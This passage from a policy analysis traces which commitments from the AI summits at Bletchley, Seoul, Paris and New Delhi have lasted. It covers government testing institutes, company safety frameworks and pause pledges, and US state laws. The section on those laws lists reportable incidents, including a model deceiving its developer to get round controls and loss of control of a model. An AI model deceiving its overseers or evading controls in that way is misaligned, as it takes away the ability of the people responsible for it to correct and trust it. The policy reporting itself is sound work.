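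- **A troika.** Three successive hosts would plan together under a roadmap covering several years, an idea taken from the EU's presidencies.
- **A small continuing team.** A few staff would stay on from one summit to the next to keep records, while the host supplied the rest.
- **Two tracks.** A core group of leading AI countries, with the main companies involved, would deal only with advanced AI. Beside it, the host would run a track on its own themes with guests of its choice.
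- **Hosts chosen two years ahead.** Countries in the core group would bid, members would vote, and the summit would move between regions.

They rejected a full permanent secretariat for now because it would be expensive, governments would have to negotiate its founding rules, and some might distrust whichever organisation ran it. China, for example, might distrust the OECD because it is not a member.

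A troika for Paris would probably have confirmed the move away from safety, because its members, South Korea, France and India, all wanted a wider agenda. The G20's troika also did little to restrain hosts who disagreed.

The core track would have been a stronger protection, because the host could not have removed advanced AI from the programme. But it would still have depended on members wanting to discuss the subject. The memo suggests 16 possible members, counting the EU. All 16 endorsed the Bletchley text, but China did not join the Seoul ministers' statement, and Britain and the United States refused to endorse the Paris one. The next text that all 16 endorsed, New Delhi's, did not mention frontier AI. The memo also leaves hosts with "final authority" over what their summits deliver, so a reluctant host could hold the discussion and publish nothing from it.

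In their memo, Velasco and colleagues give a fair account of the case against their own proposals. Heads of government agree to host because they can shape the event around their national interests, industry and political priorities. Their involvement gives the meeting prestige, which their negotiators can use to get promises from other governments. Tighter rules could reduce that prestige and put off future hosts. Britain used its freedom as host to make a narrow subject the centre of world attention in 2023. But they add that the early summits may have succeeded because particular leaders worked hard for them, not because the format was loose.

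The AI summits have never lacked volunteers to host, but other summit series have found hosts even with a fixed subject. Spain took on the military AI summit in 2026, and South Korea and the Netherlands each hosted a nuclear security summit on an agenda that the United States had largely set. The argument that governments host because they can shape the agenda therefore seems right about what makes hosting attractive, but it probably exaggerates how much freedom a government needs before it will agree. A two-track summit would still let the host attract international attention, choose guests and set half the programme.

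When Velasco and colleagues reviewed progress in July 2026, none of the main proposals had been adopted in full. Hosts still drove the agendas, the secretariat was ad hoc and the rules were informal. Velasco and colleagues again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings between summits. Governments have come closest to meeting the proposals by announcing hosts through 2028, which gives those hosts about the two years' notice the memo proposed, but they chose the hosts without the proposed vote or core group.

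### What is known about Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Switzerland is not among the memo's 16 suggested core members, so it might not have been eligible to host under that scheme. But Velasco and colleagues wanted neutral venues that the major AI powers would agree to visit, and few countries fit that description better.

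The Swiss could use the theme to bring severe risks back onto the agenda, or to cover much the same ground as New Delhi. "Innovation" was one of South Korea's additions, while France and India both put what they kept of the 2023 agenda under the heading of "trust". The Swiss also have to distinguish their summit from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, and to find wording that suits the situation described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

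Outside groups are trying to provide the continuity that the governments have not. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, said it would hold regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts and would track promises from past and future summits. A continuing team like the one proposed in the memo would do similar work but have a formal role in the preparations, whereas the Swiss government can ignore the Partnership's advice.

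## Which AI summit commitments have lasted

The New Delhi declaration gives the Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit almost nothing on frontier AI to build on. But national offices, companies and legislatures have taken over several of the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul, so the summit texts alone are a poor guide to what has lasted.

| Commitment | Position in late 2026 | What carries it |
|---|---|---|
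| States' shared statement of severe risks (2023 and 2024) | Missing from the Paris and New Delhi texts | The next host's goodwill |
| Government testing of models before release (2023) | Continues in Britain and the United States, but British access broke off in the autumn | National institutes, the companies' consent and, for Britain, American permission |
| Network of safety institutes (2024) | Ten members, under a new name | The members' own institutes |
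| International AI Safety Report (2023) | Second edition published in February 2026 | British support and the standing of its chair |
| Companies' safety frameworks (2024) | 12 of 20 signatories have published one, and some have weakened theirs | The companies' own interest, and laws in the EU and some US states |

### The shared statement of risk

No AI summit since Seoul has repeated the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm or the Seoul ministers' list of severe risks. The Paris and New Delhi texts also omit the thresholds those ministers had planned to propose and set no new date for them. A future host could quote the old passages, as South Korea quoted Bletchley, but no office is responsible for reminding hosts of them.

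Some of the same concerns now appear in American state law, where they bind companies instead of governments. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report from a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, lists the four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury
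- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely

A developer has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws allow only 24 hours if the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The fourth kind of incident closely resembles the evasion of human oversight that the Seoul ministers worried about. Researchers had raised that worry long before any summit, so the resemblance is weak evidence that legislators took the idea from Seoul.

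### Testing by governments

When Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias, a subject it had promised at Bletchley to cover.

The testing has grown. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Several other national institutes, and independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere, use its free testing software, Inspect. But without new legislation, the institute can't make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on the companies' goodwill.

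The access stopped in September 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official saying this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second model in a month that the company had not submitted. Henry de Zoete, who now directs the institute and was Rishi Sunak's AI adviser at the time of Bletchley, acknowledged the gap.

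The administration reversed its request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but the institute had gone without at least one model for longer.

The institute has a budget and a permanent staff, and Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. According to the fourth prediction about first summits, a standing body like this should make a commitment last. Its budget and staff did keep the institute open, but they could not guarantee access to the models, which belong to companies subject to another government's authority. The ten countries listed in the 2023 testing statement, including the United States, had not promised not to interfere with each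 other's access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and take up neglected research problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They also think it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. If the government took this advice, the institute's position would probably become more secure, but it would do less of the work that Britain launched it at Bletchley to do.

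The American institute has changed more than the British one. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks and on protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules. The United States still tests models before release, under its own arrangements made in 2026.

### More institutes and a network

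Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like the British one, often with British help. Germany is the latest large country to follow. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute. In September, Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to host it. Wählisch (2026) pointed out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government had not yet settled the institute's mandate, its relations with other agencies or what should happen when its researchers find a serious risk.

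AI safety institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, after leaders in Seoul had backed the idea. Its ten members in July 2026 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the summits, it has dropped the word "safety" from its name, which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay.

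Network members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good testing practice. That is a modest result for two years, but the members have kept working together while the summits turned to other subjects. India, the most recent summit host, is not a member, so the network does not depend on who hosts the next summit. China is not a member either, although Beijing has its own institute for AI safety and governance.

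The network's guidance cannot bind its members. Two months after a group that included American officials produced it, the White House asked companies to withhold their models from another member. Members continued to cooperate on methods despite this dispute over access, which is easier when the methods are not secret.

### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio and the experts working with him published an interim version of the scientific report at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. They then issued shorter updates before the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit.

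The International AI Safety Report has kept to the summits' schedule even though later hosts moved away from safety. Britain commissioned it and staffs part of its secretariat through the AI Security Institute, so it did not need a French or Indian official to renew it. However, Britain is not obliged to keep funding it, and much of its standing depends on its chair, Yoshua Bengio, personally.

The report also records what companies have done about their promises, which no summit office does. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from that November, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a safety framework, more than half of them during 2025. It cited research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

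In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created its own 40-member scientific panel on AI, which covers much more than the most capable models. If governments come to see the panel and the British-backed report as duplicates, the report is more vulnerable, because the panel has a resolution and a permanent secretariat behind it. The two could also coexist, with the report going into technical detail on severe risks and the panel addressing every UN member.

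### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). Four more joined later. The British government still kept the official list and added latecomers on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

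Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the severe risks of its models. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and the company had to release these thresholds before the French summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the companies' promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below its threshold.

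Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a test result triggers a response the company chose in advance. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards before release if a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and even while the company is still building the model if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one.

METR, a research group that tests AI models and proposed such policies in 2023, compares the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The counts below come from that paper and are as of December 2025. The percentages and the last row are calculated from its lists.

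| What the company has done | Companies | Share of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 | 60% |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 45% |
| Stated conditions for halting release | 9 | 45% |
| Stated conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
| Done all four | 6 | 30% |

The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, which is from the United Arab Emirates. Amazon and xAI had set thresholds but had not stated when they would stop developing a model, although the Seoul promise covers development as well as release.

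Two of the eight signatories without a proper framework had published something related, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six were the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, now Z.ai), Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, which did not assess the other four.

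A published framework commits a company to little if its wording is loose. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave low scores, which they say may be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague to show what a company would do or whether it had kept them.

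The frameworks have had some effect because they set thresholds that developers can report against. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Weaker promises to pause

The most demanding part of the Seoul promise was to stop if safeguards fell short. The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. These four were among the six companies whose frameworks had contained every element in the table. The institute did not assess the other two, Microsoft and G42.

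Anthropic's case is the best documented. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, the company pledged to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more open to scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade, a B−, partly because it provides for outside reviews, but one of them judged that the company's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across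 the board".

The reviewers also found that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

These changes may not technically break the Seoul promise, because each company defines its own thresholds and can rewrite them. A grader who checked only whether a framework existed would give Anthropic the same mark before and after February 2026. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, compliance has continued, but the depth of the commitment has fallen.

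The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on extreme risks, and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns, so it is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) makes this point and reports Mistral's defence. Mistral publishes its models for others to adapt, and it argued that the grading penalises this approach even though each customer can build in the controls it needs. This is a better answer to criticism of Mistral's safeguards than to its failure to publish the framework it had promised.

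Anyone can check the claim about pauses by comparing the old and new versions, so it does not depend much on the reviewers' opinions. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions and lists three more revisions between version 3.0 and 26 May 2026.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each set the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and on terms that others can verify. Governments would have to arrange such a pause, and no AI summit text deals with it.

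### Laws that now require frameworks

Part of the Seoul commitments is now law in some US states. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York has passed a similar law, and the Future of Life Institute also lists one in Illinois.

In the EU, companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code requires them to define measurable tiers for each severe risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, while xAI has accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

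These laws matter most for companies that no longer want to keep their promises. A company that ignores California's law faces fines, not just the bad publicity it would get for abandoning its Seoul pledge. But legislators let companies choose their own thresholds, so a developer that weakens its framework and publishes the new version only has to follow the weaker one. The reporting rules are stricter because the law defines an incident, and companies cannot change that definition.

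The laws also apply to few of the companies that missed the Seoul deadline. California's law does not apply to the Chinese signatories unless they operate there on a large scale. Chinese rules require AI services to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they do not directly address catastrophic risks.

### Where the work has moved

The US government now has the most influence over testing AI models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the beginnings of a workable system but objected that the framework was not mandatory.

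In practice, the government has not always left companies a choice. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to suspend it. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

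By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so nobody outside the arrangement could check it. Conner could not establish which models it covers or whether it allows companies to share them with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, sued in September to obtain the framework. Britain, by contrast, published the Bletchley testing statement and the names of everyone who backed it.

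On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point White House plan that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give the title Trump used, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Ten days later, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

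All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The new plan goes further on audits, which almost no company had accepted, according to the Future of Life Institute. But it leaves out the Seoul signatories from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, and it is also voluntary.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI directly, without a third country as host. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but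 Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks included this.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is open to every UN member, and the General Assembly has already scheduled a second meeting in New York in 2027. The Dialogue is more like the Paris and New Delhi summits than Bletchley, since it covers AI governance broadly and has no testers or companies under its control.

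These venues fulfil some of the summits' commitments and come closer to replacing others. The idea of government testing has succeeded, since the American government now does routinely what ten governments and the EU only planned to do in 2023. But testing is less of a shared effort, because Britain's institute and the others see American models only when Washington allows it. The White House plan is closer to a replacement for the summits' company promises, and it involves fewer companies and only one government. The US–China talks could achieve more on severe risks than any summit text, since the two countries have most of the leading developers, but the countries left out would have no say.

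The newer venues could also fail, and the summits would still be useful if they did. An American president can cancel the accord and the testing framework, and the talks with China depend on relations between the two leaders. Governments have announced hosts for the AI summits through 2028.

### Would it have happened without the summits?

Company frameworks existed before governments asked for them. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, two months before Bletchley. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by the time of the Seoul summit, whose commitments drew on all three companies' policies, as Ritchie and colleagues write. The leading developers would therefore very probably have had frameworks anyway. (Britain had announced its summit in June 2023, so even Anthropic's policy may owe something to the expectation of it.)

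The evidence that the summits had an effect is stronger for the other nine companies. More than half of the 12 frameworks came out in 2025. METR's list had all 12 companies by that March, weeks after the deadline set in Seoul, and the same 12 in December. A burst of publication around a summit, followed by nine months with no new names, looks like the effect of a deadline. The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI, due to start in August 2025, also gave companies a reason to prepare, but they would not explain why publication stopped in the spring.

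Chinese companies offer a rough comparison between signatories and non-signatories. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed at Seoul or soon after, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, and none of the five has a published framework on record. Signing by itself seems to have made little difference where neither customers nor regulators expected a framework. Seoul may have had an indirect influence. According to a Carnegie Endowment article that METR cites, Chinese companies have their own AI Safety Commitments, which mirror the Seoul ones.

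GovAI, a research centre, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, which credits the companies more than the summits. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and a California senator introduced an earlier bill requiring written safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, although the governor vetoed it that September. The summits may have made such laws easier to pass by getting more companies to write frameworks, so that legislators had to require only what much of the industry had already accepted. Stelling and colleagues note that laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account.

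Germany's new institute is a good test of whether the Bletchley summit led governments to create such bodies, because it came more than two years later. Wählisch reports that the subject gained wide attention in Germany when people began to worry that criminals might use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to attack the financial system. A new model's capabilities, rather than a summit, seem to have made the decision urgent. The same model's hacking ability also preceded the American restrictions of June 2026. Other governments might therefore have built testing bodies by 2026 even if Britain had never held a summit.

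Without the summit, other governments would probably have built such bodies later, and perhaps in different forms. Germany chose a type of body that Britain had already run for more than two years, with an established network to join and free software to use. This fits the sociological account of institutions, in which new bodies copy respected older ones. Britain had its taskforce before the summit, but the summit presented it to governments that might want one too.
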